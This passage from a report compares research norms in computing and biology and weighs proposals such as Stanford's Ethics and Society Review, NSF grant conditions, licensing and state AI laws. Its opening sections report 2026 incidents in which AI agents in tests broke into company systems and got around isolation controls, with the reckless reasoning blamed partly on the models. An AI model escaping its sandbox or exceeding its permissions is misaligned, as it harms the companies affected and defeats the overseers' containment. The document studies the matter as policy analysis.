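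The argument that companies use fear as a distraction is weaker as a reason to ignore future risks. Chirag Shah, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, told UW News' *Q&A* (2026) that he half agreed with Gebru's version of it. He also agreed with Hinton about the security threat, worrying that "we may not have time or opportunity to react, fix or reverse", and saw no contradiction between the two positions. The events of 2026 also made present and future harm harder to separate. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company suffers a present harm, and the break-in is a small example of what people like Bengio predict on a larger scale.

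In June 2023, Shah sat on a public panel with two other professors interviewed in 2026, the lawyer Ryan Calo and the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan. *Experts From the University of Washington Say Fear Surrounding AI Technology Is Misplaced* (Bray, 2023) covered the panel. By September 2026, all three had expressed some concern about the break-ins. Calo was suspicious of the timing and wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to look as frightening as Anthropic's, but he still found the behavior worrying. Caliskan thought people should expect unforeseen exploits by default when a complex AI system can act on other complex systems.

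### Ordinary bad engineering

Franziska Roesner, a computer security professor at the same university, gave a third interpretation. She found the hacks "somewhat alarming" because companies were building complicated, connected systems and apparently running them without standard safeguards or audits, not because of any runaway AI. She described the results as "unsurprising to security experts" but "sensationalized as AI risk".

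Anthropic's first explanation supports her. In July the company described its incidents mainly as operational failures, because its staff had left the tests connected to the internet. Cutting that connection would have prevented the incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, likewise told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work, which was one reason to start with better security.

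But in September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic attributed more of the responsibility to the models. The company said that the botched setup had given them the opportunity, and that their own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to take it. OpenAI's models also had to get around controls meant to isolate them. Any control a program can defeat was inadequate to begin with, as a security expert could point out, but the standard for an adequate control keeps rising as models become better at hacking. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that computer security will take years to catch up and that AI is advancing much faster.

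Noah Smith, a computer scientist and the University of Washington's vice provost for AI, thought outsiders could not yet judge the risk. "We don't know enough about the cage the beast was in," he said. The risk depended on each model's access, permissions and safeguards. A test could show that a model had an important new ability without showing that it posed the wider danger people inferred.

Roesner and Bengio disagree less about practical measures than it first appears. Someone who blames poor engineering and someone who fears extinction can both support the October letter's proposals for isolated test systems and mandatory incident reports. They disagree about whether companies can safely continue once they have fixed their safeguards. They can if the problem is engineering, but if it is the models' growing ability, better safeguards only delay the danger.

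### Safety research as the university's contribution

The remaining position is that professors help most by studying how to make AI safe. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that the October signers called for more of this work, and that two of them, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, jointly lead the research program at Canada's AI safety institute. Universities have an advantage here because a tenured professor can publish a result that embarrasses a company and keep their job.

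Evaluation is a natural subject for such research. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) describes a panel on making AI serve people, held by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center shortly after Coxon's resignation. Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council said that an evaluation nobody had validated or audited was "just a marketing stunt". Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, wanted tests that measure an AI system's effects on people as well as its behavior. He opposed leaving evaluation to a short list of approved organizations, because members of the public might report problems that experts would miss. Neither man was a professor, and the panel's academic speaker, Amit Goldenberg of the business school, talked mainly about which interactions with AI improve human well-being. The panelists discussed how others should test and report on AI, but said little about what computer scientists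 should refrain from building.

Academics who do want to test the most powerful models cannot examine unreleased ones without a company's permission, and few can afford to train anything comparable. A university team could answer questions like Smith's about the cage, but only if OpenAI gave it access.

Safety research can also speed up the technology it is supposed to restrain. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior, hoping to make AI follow human wishes. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the current race. The original work wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a chatbot trained without it would probably be more dangerous, but researchers can't assume a project is harmless because its purpose is safety.

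Max Mendoza, a UCLA student who leads a campus AI safety group, raised a different doubt, telling the Daily Bruin that the main bottleneck was the incentives of individuals, companies and countries. If he is right, universities could discover excellent safety methods that companies decline to use because using them takes time or money.

Of the four positions, this one requires the least of a professor, who can follow it by applying for a new grant. That helps explain its appeal, and following it may still be the best use of many people's skills. But it gives a department no reason to object if one of its laboratories studies how to contain AI agents while another works on making them better at improving themselves.

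## Comparing the cases to explain why computing's norms stayed weak

Computer science departments face few rules about what their AI laboratories may build. A biology department that depends on federal grants has to be more careful, because one forbidden experiment could cost it that funding. The six computing cases and the two from the life sciences differ in several ways that might explain this contrast.

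| Case | The hazard, and whether experts agreed on it | Who could withhold money or publication | Inspection | Threat of legislation | Cost of complying | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria escaping a laboratory; agreement on caution, not on the size of the risk | NIH | University committees | At least 12 bills in Congress | A seven-month halt, then safer laboratories and slower work | Binding federal rules, looser from 1979 |
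| ACM codes and licensing | Faulty or harmful software; disagreement about military uses | ACM, for its own publications | Only after a complaint | A Texas license | Almost nothing | A voluntary code |
| Cryptography papers | Help to foreign governments; the NSA and many academics disagreed | NSF for grants, journals for papers | The NSA read what authors sent | Yes | Small edits or a short delay | A habit of open publication |
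| SDI missile defense | Software nobody could trust in a war; computer scientists disagreed | The SDI office, which wanted the work | Expert panels judged the program, not the researchers | No | Giving up SDI money | Nothing binding |
| Security research | Break-ins, stolen data and disrupted networks; broad agreement | Leading conferences | Ethics committees; software makers can confirm reports | A criminal law already applied | A wait of about three months | Coordinated disclosure |
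| Dangerous pathogens and mirror life | A laboratory-made pandemic (sharp disagreement); mirror bacteria (broad agreement) | NIH and other federal agencies | University committees; federal audits under the 2026 policy | An executive order in 2025 | Whole projects in flu research; little for mirror life | Limits on federal funding |
| Machine-learning conferences | Misuse, bias and lost privacy; no agreement on what authors can foresee | The conferences, which rarely did | Reviewers read flagged papers | No | An hour or two of writing | A checklist |
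| AI risk in universities | Loss of control of advanced AI; sharp disagreement | Funders and conferences, but none has | No | Proposals aimed at companies | Nothing for most signers | Open letters |

Only recombinant DNA, dangerous pathogens and security research ended up with rules that regularly change what researchers do. In all three, someone besides the researcher can check compliance. The threat of legislation explains the differences between cases less well. It encouraged biologists to accept strict rules in 1975, but cryptographers under a similar threat agreed only to a voluntary scheme, and ACM opposed the Texas license.

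The next table shows which cases fit each of seven common explanations for computing's weak norms. An explanation fits a case if the factor visibly helped to produce the outcome, whether the norm was strong or weak. The factor's presence alone isn't enough. Computing was a young field in all six of its cases, for example, so its youth would otherwise seem to explain them all. These classifications are judgments, and a reader could reasonably classify a case or two differently.

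| Explanation | Cases it fits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No funder had both the power and the wish to impose rules | All except security research | 7 |
| Methods are so general that researchers can't tell whom they might harm | All except cryptography and SDI | 6 |
| Entry is cheap and publication is fast | Recombinant DNA, pathogens and mirror life, cryptography, machine-learning conferences | 4 |
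| Researchers depend on military or industrial money | ACM, SDI, AI risk | 3 |
| The field had no early, visible accident | Security research, pathogens, AI risk | 3 |
| Professional societies are too fragmented to act together | ACM, machine-learning conferences, AI risk | 3 |
| The profession is young and has no licenses | ACM, machine-learning conferences | 2 |

### A funder that wants rules

NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, and it wanted rules, partly because leading biologists had asked for them. In computing, the organizations that wanted rules were usually not the ones with the power to enforce them. The NSA wanted to restrict cryptography papers in 1980, but the researchers it worried about had applied for grants from the National Science Foundation, which expected to restrict basic research very rarely. ACM had no research money to withhold. NeurIPS could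 keep authors out of a conference they badly wanted to attend, but it almost never did so on ethical grounds.

The SDI shows that a single powerful funder does not strengthen norms of responsibility if it wants the work done. The SDI office could have attached strict conditions to its contracts, but its job was to build a missile defense, so it had no reason to make researchers consider whether they should take part.

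Biology followed the same pattern when its funder valued the research. NIH helped pay for the 2011 bird flu experiments and later chose which of its proposals the review panel would see. The much stricter policy of 2026 came from the White House. American biology therefore had no strong norm on dangerous pathogens for most of the time that NIH made the decisions.

Security research is the exception, because no funder imposed coordinated disclosure. That practice grew out of a bargain between researchers and software companies, and the leading conferences later added it to their rules. Security researchers trained and worked in the same departments as other computer scientists, so computing's culture doesn't rule out an effective norm.

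The funder explanation comes first partly by definition, since a norm can't be strong unless someone can withhold something researchers need. Its substantive claim is that funders have different motives. A health agency has good reason to worry that a laboratory it funds might start an epidemic, whereas a military sponsor wants research that gives its own side an advantage, and harming an enemy may be the purpose of the work.

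### General methods and unknown victims

The biologists who called for a halt in 1974 could name the experiments to stop, because the danger came from particular genes in particular bacteria. Computer scientists often publish methods with thousands of possible uses. A faster way to train neural networks might help a hospital or a secret police force, and its inventor may never learn of either use.

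*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) discusses this distance from the consequences as part of a comparison between AI development and medicine. Doctors act on a patient's body and often see the result soon afterward. AI developers work in large teams, may never learn what their choices did to anyone, and can rarely trace a failure to one person's decision. Mittelstadt cites evidence that professionals behave less ethically when they are far from potential victims.

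Security research supports this explanation, because its disclosure norm works well for flaws in particular products but much less well for general methods of finding flaws.

But the SDI had a single, well-known purpose, and computing still produced no rule about working on it. The NSA could also say fairly precisely what it feared from cryptography papers. Generality makes a rule harder to write but not impossible, as the broad and rather vague 2026 policy on biology shows.

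### Cheap entry and fast publication

Computing researchers can often ignore a norm because they need little from anyone else. Two young computer scientists could train their own GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version, and authors could post papers online after ICLR rejected them. The NSA's voluntary review also mattered less as cryptography grew.

In 1975, by contrast, very few people could splice DNA, and most of them needed NIH funding. Dependence on funding also helps explain why scientists could give up mirror life so completely, since nobody could pursue it for long without a lot of money.

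Cost does not determine whether research can be restrained, though. The largest AI models are expensive, as missile defense was, and only a few organizations can afford to train them. Yet no leading company paused when thousands of people asked for a six-month halt in 2023. Security research developed its disclosure norm even though anyone with a computer can look for flaws and publish them within minutes.

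If entry costs matter as much as supporters of this explanation think, biologists will find their own norms harder to maintain, because biology's tools are becoming cheap and widely available.

### Military and industrial money

A researcher who depends on a sponsor has an incentive not to question what the sponsor is building. Some of Parnas's colleagues told him that the missile defense software was impossible but that the program would pay for good research. Decades later, Vardi gave a talk on how automation hurts workers, and a listener told him "Don't give talks like this" because they would be bad for funding. Vardi recalled this in *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, and added that companies fund many academics and have close ties to ACM itself. Kerne (2026), in *'AI' and Computer Science*, wrote that questioning the progress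 of AI would not help a researcher win the next grant or attract the most students.

These are individual impressions. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how many computer science professors had received money from technology companies. They searched the websites and published CVs of 267 tenure-track professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The shares below leave out professors who had not published enough information to classify.

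| Professors | Received a grant or award from one of the companies | Had any financial tie, including a past job or student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 52% is probably the most useful figure, but it leaves out 118 of the 267 professors, whom the Abdallas could not classify. If none of those had received company money, the share would fall to 29%. The Abdallas also counted a small award early in a career the same as a large current grant. The AI ethicists were no more likely than other AI professors to have had direct funding, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled them out for grants.

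The study measured contact with industry but not its effects, such as whether funded professors chose different problems or were slower to criticize companies. The Abdallas acknowledged that the four universities were elite and that the results might not apply elsewhere. They also said they could not prove that the companies meant to influence anyone.

The Abdallas' comparison of technology companies with the tobacco industry drew the strongest reaction. Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that reviewers at one conference rejected their paper as "conspiratorial". Some academics told the brothers that peer review would protect research from a sponsor's influence. The Abdallas replied that medicine also has peer review, but medical researchers still treat tobacco money as a serious conflict of interest. They conceded that the comparison was imperfect, since people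 generally think technology companies have done more good than harm.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgments in papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded the research. Of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, about 10% acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit funding. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

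Their 10% is far below the Abdallas' 52% because it counts money for a particular paper, while the Abdallas counted money received at any time in a career. It is also a minimum, since authors don't always name their sponsors, and NeurIPS was not among the ten conferences. Even so, public and nonprofit funders paid for a large part of AI research in those years and could have attached conditions to it. That supports the view that computing lacked funders willing to set such conditions more than the view that industry had bought the field. Public funders may since have lost some of this influence. Vardi (2025), in *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*, warned that federal money was shrinking as companies came to dominate the field.

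The best evidence on how industry money might shape research comes from studies of social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and most of those papers did not disclose the ties. The ties were common in research on why people share misinformation but rare in research on how the platforms work. Only 21% of the authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration.

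A company can produce this pattern without asking anyone to change a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose honest work already suits it. Those scientists publish more, win promotion and later judge other people's papers. Something similar could happen in AI, where academics need companies' models much as social media researchers need companies' data. But nobody has shown that it has weakened norms in AI.

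Several facts count against money as the main cause. In 2021 ACM's conference on fairness and accountability suspended its sponsorship relationship with Google after the company removed two leaders of its AI ethics team, though Vardi, in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, called this practically the only serious discussion he had seen at ACM of its ties to such companies. One of those companies supports the $1 million prize for ACM's Turing Award. At NeurIPS, authors whose papers came entirely from universities opted out of impact statements more often than authors from companies did. And in 2026, AI company employees organized before professors did, although their salaries came from the companies they were criticizing.

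Abdalla told Williams that many academics cared about the problem, but that "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed" by losing the money. This explains why a professor acting alone might not refuse a grant, but not why the profession has no shared rule, which would protect the first to refuse.

### Accidents and scandals

Rob Reich thinks professions often wait for a scandal before they change. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he cited Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee study, and said he would prefer AI researchers to act before a scandal happens. Mittelstadt also traces much of medicine's research ethics to such abuses and argues that AI development has not had a comparable turning point.

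Official action followed both the Morris worm and the American laboratory lapses of 2014 within months. The lack of an AI accident probably mattered for many years, because it made a catastrophe easy to dismiss as remote, as Bengio once did.

However, biologists regulated recombinant DNA because of what might happen, though there had been no known accidents, and scientists renounced mirror bacteria for the same reason before anyone could make them.

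Computing has also had scandals that changed little. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The Boston Globe declared that computer science faced an ethics crisis. Vardi disagreed, arguing that the remedy was legislation, not moral outrage. He changed his mind about the crisis in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (2025), partly because technology workers did not seem to be asking whether their employers served the public good, though he still wanted new laws.

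The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 may turn out to be the accident that AI had lacked. So far they have led to a scientists' letter and proposals for international oversight, but biologists also took almost two years to get from their 1974 letter to NIH's permanent guidelines.

### Professional history and licensing

Reich compares AI science to a "late-stage teenager" that became powerful before learning to control itself. He points out that computer science took shape only in the 1950s and 1960s, and that its graduates gained great social power only in the 2000s. Medicine and law are much older and require licenses.

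Reich's main comparison is with CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. One of its inventors, Jennifer Doudna, helped bring about a moratorium on using it to alter human eggs, sperm or embryos. When a researcher in China edited embryos anyway, journals rejected his papers and conference organizers withdrew his invitations. Reich then asked whether anyone could name an AI scientist who had lost their place in the field because of a model they built, and said almost nobody could.

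The CRISPR story is mixed evidence for Reich's view. The moratorium did not stop the experiment, and the harshest penalty, prison, came from the Chinese government. But peers ostracized the researcher, and they needed no license to do it. Computer scientists could already refuse invitations and papers in the same way. In 2018, Walsh's group took similar action against KAIST and got a promise within days.

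Mittelstadt gives several reasons why AI lacks medicine's professional ethics. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a legal duty to put patients' interests first. They also have centuries of professional history, tested ways of turning principles into everyday practice, and boards that can punish misconduct. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and a company's main legal duty is to its shareholders. The ACM and IEEE codes remain short and theoretical compared with medicine's.

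This describes the difference between a doctor and a software developer well, but it explains less about research, because a biologist who splices DNA also has no patient and usually no license. Molecular biology was only a few decades old when its leaders called for the 1974 moratorium. Physics is much older than computing, but its professional society also declined to take political positions during the Vietnam War.

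Professional history is most useful for explaining the ACM and conference cases. When Texas wanted to license software engineers, ACM's Council objected that the field had no agreed standards to test them on. When NeurIPS asked authors to predict the effects of their work, some replied that nobody had trained them to do it. Security researchers had no license or long tradition either, but they developed standards by arguing about particular flaws for two decades.

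### Fragmented societies

Vardi's explanation is that nobody can speak for the whole field. In a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, he listed the separate organizations that serve AI researchers. ACM's interest group on AI sponsors no major AI conference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence runs one leading conference, an independent society runs another, and attempts to bring the two together have failed. NeurIPS, which drew more than 13,000 people in 2023, has its own foundation.

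Vardi searched that year's NeurIPS call for papers for the word "risk" and found it only in a warning that papers breaking certain requirements could "risk being removed without consideration". He acknowledged that NeurIPS had a code of ethics and could review papers for harm. But he thought AI, like climate change, was a problem that no single researcher or conference could solve, and he wanted one of the societies to bring the field together to discuss it.

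Two years later, the magazine's editor-in-chief, James Larus, was even more pessimistic about ACM. He wrote in Communications of the ACM (2026) that ACM had become more a publisher than a professional society. Of its $25.2 million revenue in 2024, only $1.4 million came from membership fees, while $19.3 million came from its digital library. Larus also wrote that he had not seen ACM's name in the fierce debates about AI's future. This may be slightly harsh, since the same issue advertised an ACM summit on responsible AI. *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, agreed with much of his criticism. It added that ACM holds no annual meeting for the whole field, and that the Computing Research Association, not ACM, brings department heads together.

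Fragmentation weakens enforcement in machine learning because researchers can submit a rejected paper to another conference. It also helps explain why hundreds of scientists signed the October 2026 letter as individuals while no society spoke for them.

But security research is fragmented too, and its four leading conferences still moved toward similar rules despite having different organizers. In 1974, biologists worked through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and then relied on NIH, rather than acting through a single society. Even a united society can enforce a norm only if its members want one. When ACM was a larger presence in a much smaller field, it declined to oppose military computing or support licensing.

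### Did computing need stronger norms?

All seven explanations assume that computing's weak norms were a failure. A defender of the field could argue that openness did more good than restrictions would have, and that biology's record is weaker than its reputation suggests.

Cryptography is the best example of the benefits of open publication. If the NSA had won the power to review every paper, researchers might have published public-key methods later or in a weaker form, and people might have waited longer for secure communication over the internet. In computer security, open publication pushed companies to fix flaws in their products.

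Biology's restrictions had drawbacks, and nobody knows whether the recombinant DNA rules prevented an accident. Flu researchers never agreed on which experiments were too dangerous. Renouncing mirror life required no sacrifice from most scientists. The federal policy of 2026 is strict, but it was written by officials rather than biologists.

Much of this dissent is right. Biologists governed themselves most successfully when the restrictions were temporary or imposed little burden, which reduces the contrast between the fields. The NSA's preferred norm would also probably have been a bad one. A field can have weak norms because its members considered the proposed rules and had good reasons to reject them.

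The argument is less convincing against norms in general. Coordinated disclosure kept nearly all the benefits of openness, because researchers still publish after giving companies time to act. The recombinant DNA rules did not prevent a large biotechnology industry from growing, and NIH relaxed them once it had better evidence. Both are closer to a delay than to the permanent secrecy that critics of restrictions usually have in mind.

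The case for openness in cryptography also doesn't apply to every kind of research. Once a capable AI model is available for anyone to download, its makers cannot take it back, and they may have no equivalent of the patch that a software vendor can release before the deadline for disclosing a flaw.

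## Proposals for stronger norms and the evidence for them

Several proposals would make researchers consider harm before they receive funding, much earlier than conferences do. Stanford University has tried this since 2020.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a faculty panel that considers how a project might harm society, which federal rules tell human-subjects boards to disregard. Its power comes from funding. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does not release a grant until the applicants have completed the review, which works as follows:

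1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panelists read each one. One knows the field, and the other comes from a different discipline.
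4. The panel recommends funding immediately or asks the applicants for a further response.
5. HAI makes the final decision after receiving the panel's recommendation.

The panel's exchanges with applicants take one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

One team in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to develop noninvasive sensors to measure stress at work. The team recognized that oppressive employers or governments could use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team replied with plans to protect its own data, which did not address what would happen once a company sold the sensors. The team finally agreed to explain the sensors' privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel recommended the grant. Other engineers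 might copy those features, but an employer could still buy sensors without them.

*ESR* reports the founders' evaluation of the first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked for a further response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In a survey of the small-grant winners, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews about 15 of the projects, four researchers could name something specific they had changed. One team had been studying well-being in buildings and was considering making privacy its main research question.

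These results are encouraging but weak. Only 23 projects answered the survey, so the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The researchers described their own behavior, nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

One objection is that a panel that approves everything mostly gives projects a respectable label. The founders could reply that they set out to improve projects, and that applicants prepare more carefully when they expect questions. One engineer said their team had spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. This effect is real, and an approval rate would not measure it. But it depends on applicants caring what the panel thinks, and a strong norm also has to influence people who don't care.

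Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of HAI's projects. In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and the ESR's instructions led them to realize that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than the researchers first offered. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back for more help. The ESR then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

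Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due that August, still required the one-page statement and listed the review's recommendation among the selection criteria. But each grant was worth at most $75,000, and HAI expected to award about 25. A professor who disliked the panel's advice could look for money elsewhere. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers outside the program had asked the panel for advice and that its staff had begun expanding into other areas of engineering. Still, most of the evidence comes from a single institute at a wealthy university.

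### The National Academies report and NSF

A condition on federal grants would be much harder to avoid. In 2022 the National Academies recommended that all sponsors of computing research require applicants to address ethical and social effects in their proposals. Sponsors would also put people with relevant expertise on review panels, have researchers report problems that arose during the work, and check after about five years whether these measures had helped.

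The committee cited Stanford's review as a promising experiment but did not copy it. It wanted applicants to discuss ethics throughout the proposal, because a separate section would make the subject look like an afterthought. It also recommended that universities offer researchers expert advice on ethics, as many already do on statistics, instead of creating another central review board. Researchers can accept advice more easily than a veto, but they can also ignore it. The committee admitted that there was little if any data on whether its recommendations would work.

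Congress soon turned part of the idea into law. The CHIPS and Science Act, as published on GovInfo, gave NSF 24 months from August 9, 2022, to require ethical and social considerations in proposals where they applied. NSF had also paid for the National Academies study. By its own past estimates, it provides roughly four-fifths of federal funding for basic computer science research at universities, so it could do for computing what NIH had done for recombinant DNA.

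NSF has been slow to act. It asked the public for ideas only in late August 2024, after the deadline, and accepted responses until December 13. The Stanford group pointed out that applicants already had to describe how their work might benefit society, so NSF could ask about harm as well. The group acknowledged that this would take more of reviewers' time and suggested adding one or two people to existing panels.

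NSF later archived the request. It also postponed its planned 2026 grant guide while the White House budget office revised government-wide rules, according to a notice from UCSF. In July 2026, NSF proposed a complete overhaul of the guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), a summary written for a federation of biology societies, does not list a requirement to discuss social harm among the main changes. More than two years after the deadline, NSF does not appear to have imposed such a requirement.

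The same draft sets detailed conditions on other subjects, including foreign ties, security training and immediate public access to papers, so NSF can attach conditions to grants when the government wants them.

That ability is also the best reason to worry about the proposal. Under the draft, senior officials would review funding recommendations, and NSF could end a grant because of "changes in priorities". An administration could use a rule about social harm to reject research it disliked politically. The National Academies committee wanted sponsors to publish their criteria and appoint diverse expert panels, which would make abuse easier to notice. These measures would not prevent abuse if officials could overrule the panels, so a good rule would also need an independent appeals process.

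### Ethics flags that follow a paper

Conferences could do more without waiting for a funder. Nishi and colleagues found that authors rarely changed their methods after ICLR flagged their papers for ethics concerns and rejected them. They suggest requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit the work again. Authors would tell the new conference in confidence what type of concern reviewers had raised, and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would look at the issue without passing on the earlier reviews to the people judging the paper.

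This would close off the easiest way to escape an ethics flag, which is to submit the paper to another conference. But reviewers flag papers inconsistently, as NeurIPS found in 2021, and authors would reasonably object to carrying a bad judgment from one conference to the next. Nishi and colleagues reply that the new conference would not have to follow the earlier verdict. It is harder to ensure that authors are honest about earlier flags. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so another conference could check those, but NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if the authors agree.

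They also propose requiring an ethics check before researchers can submit a full paper. Reviewers could then question the data collection or experimental design while authors could still change it. No major machine-learning conference seems to have tried this, and it would be a burden in a field where researchers often decide where to submit only weeks before a deadline. It would also not cover anyone willing to skip the conference and post the work online.

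### Limits on releasing models and code

Sometimes a paper is harmless but the model or code released with it could do harm. The National Academies committee recommended that professional societies set criteria for releasing such research products. Researchers could restrict a product's use through a license, control access and monitor what people do with it, or release a weakened version. They could also keep the product private, and reviewers would not reject a paper for that reason alone.

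If a group trained a model to identify strangers and restricted access to it in one of these ways, a conference could check the arrangements before accepting the paper. Reviewers would then have something more definite to assess than a paragraph about privacy.

Voluntary guidance of this sort already exists, but it doesn't bind researchers who want to release everything. In May 2021, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, recommended that researchers consider the consequences early and disclose the risks, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative* (2024).

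Other people may also rebuild whatever a researcher withholds, as happened with GPT-2 and Evo 2. Supporters can answer that a delay is often enough, as it is in coordinated disclosure. In AI, a delay helps when somebody will use the time, for instance to build a tool that detects a model's output. If nobody will build a defense, a delay only postpones the harm, and the case for withholding depends on how many other groups could do the same work. Few can soon after a discovery or when a model is very expensive to build, so restrictions are most useful in those cases.

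### Licensing AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring a license to build commercial AI products. To get one, engineers would complete standardized training and demonstrate competence. They would then have to follow technical and ethical standards written by their own profession, and could lose their livelihood for seriously substandard work.

Sharma, a law professor, thinks licensing would help engineers stand up to their employers. An engineer told to release an unsafe product could refuse because the company could not legally hire an unlicensed replacement. That is an advantage over a resignation like Coxon's, which leaves the employer free to hire anyone.

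Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced within months to help hospitals with COVID-19. Reviews later found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested, and concluded that none was ready for patients, though some hospitals were already using them. Licensed engineers would probably have avoided some of these mistakes. The example is less helpful on AI risk, where experts disagree about what a competent engineer should do.

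ACM objected to the Texas license on similar grounds in 1999, arguing that nobody knew how to test whether software was safe. Sharma responds that engineers should develop standards for each area of use. This is feasible for medical AI, where regulators and hospitals already know a good deal about testing products. For the most advanced general models, a license might certify little more than familiarity with methods that the models' own developers consider inadequate.

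The proposal would also not cover most university research, because it applies to commercial products. A professor could publish a dangerous method without a license but would need one to turn it into a product. Any influence on universities would be indirect. Students would want courses that qualified them for a license, so departments would have to teach the profession's standards, and some professors would need licenses to consult or start companies.

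### Ethics in computing courses

The National Academies recommended that departments change their teaching, which they can do without a licensing law. In Embedded EthiCS, a model that began at Harvard and that Stanford also uses, instructors put ethical questions into ordinary programming courses. This reaches students who would never choose an ethics class. One Stanford course has included a mock ESR, so students practice the review before they face a real one.

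The measured effects are mostly on attitudes. *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (Horton, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) reported that students at the University of Toronto became more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with it, but neither change shows that a student would later turn down a project on ethical grounds.

Better evidence on behavior comes from outside computing. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to a class session on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then examined receipts from campus restaurants. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the other group. So a single session can change what people do, at least for a while. But skipping a hamburger is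 much easier than giving up a thesis topic, especially one that a supervisor wants the student to pursue.

Poor teaching may also put students off. Mav Levin, a Stanford computer science student, told The Stanford Daily that he enjoyed the ethics material connected to technical work but strongly disliked the parts that were "vague and repetitive".

A more basic limitation of teaching is that undergraduates do not choose what laboratories study. Teaching can give future researchers the vocabulary and habits to follow a norm and make them more willing to support one, but it does not create a penalty for breaking one. Its effect on research would also take years to appear.

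### New state laws on AI developers

Three states have imposed legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. The table draws on two 2026 summaries, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
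| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to New York's and California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California and New York count a developer as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, and many research universities take in more than that. But California's SB 53 applies only to those who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which would cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and no university is known to have done it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly excluded accredited colleges and universities doing academic research from its definition of large developers. Illinois also aims its audits at large developers, so they are unlikely to apply to university labs.

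These laws regulate whoever trains and releases a large model but do not cover the research behind it, so they would have little effect on a professor who found a way to halve the cost of training. The professor could publish the method without notifying anyone, although a company that used it might have to describe its precautions and report accidents.

California's law also affects universities by setting up a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. Academics badly need computing power to study large models, so whoever runs the cluster could require a review like Stanford's before granting access. That would create a new enforcement point for AI research, although researchers with company money could still get computing power elsewhere.

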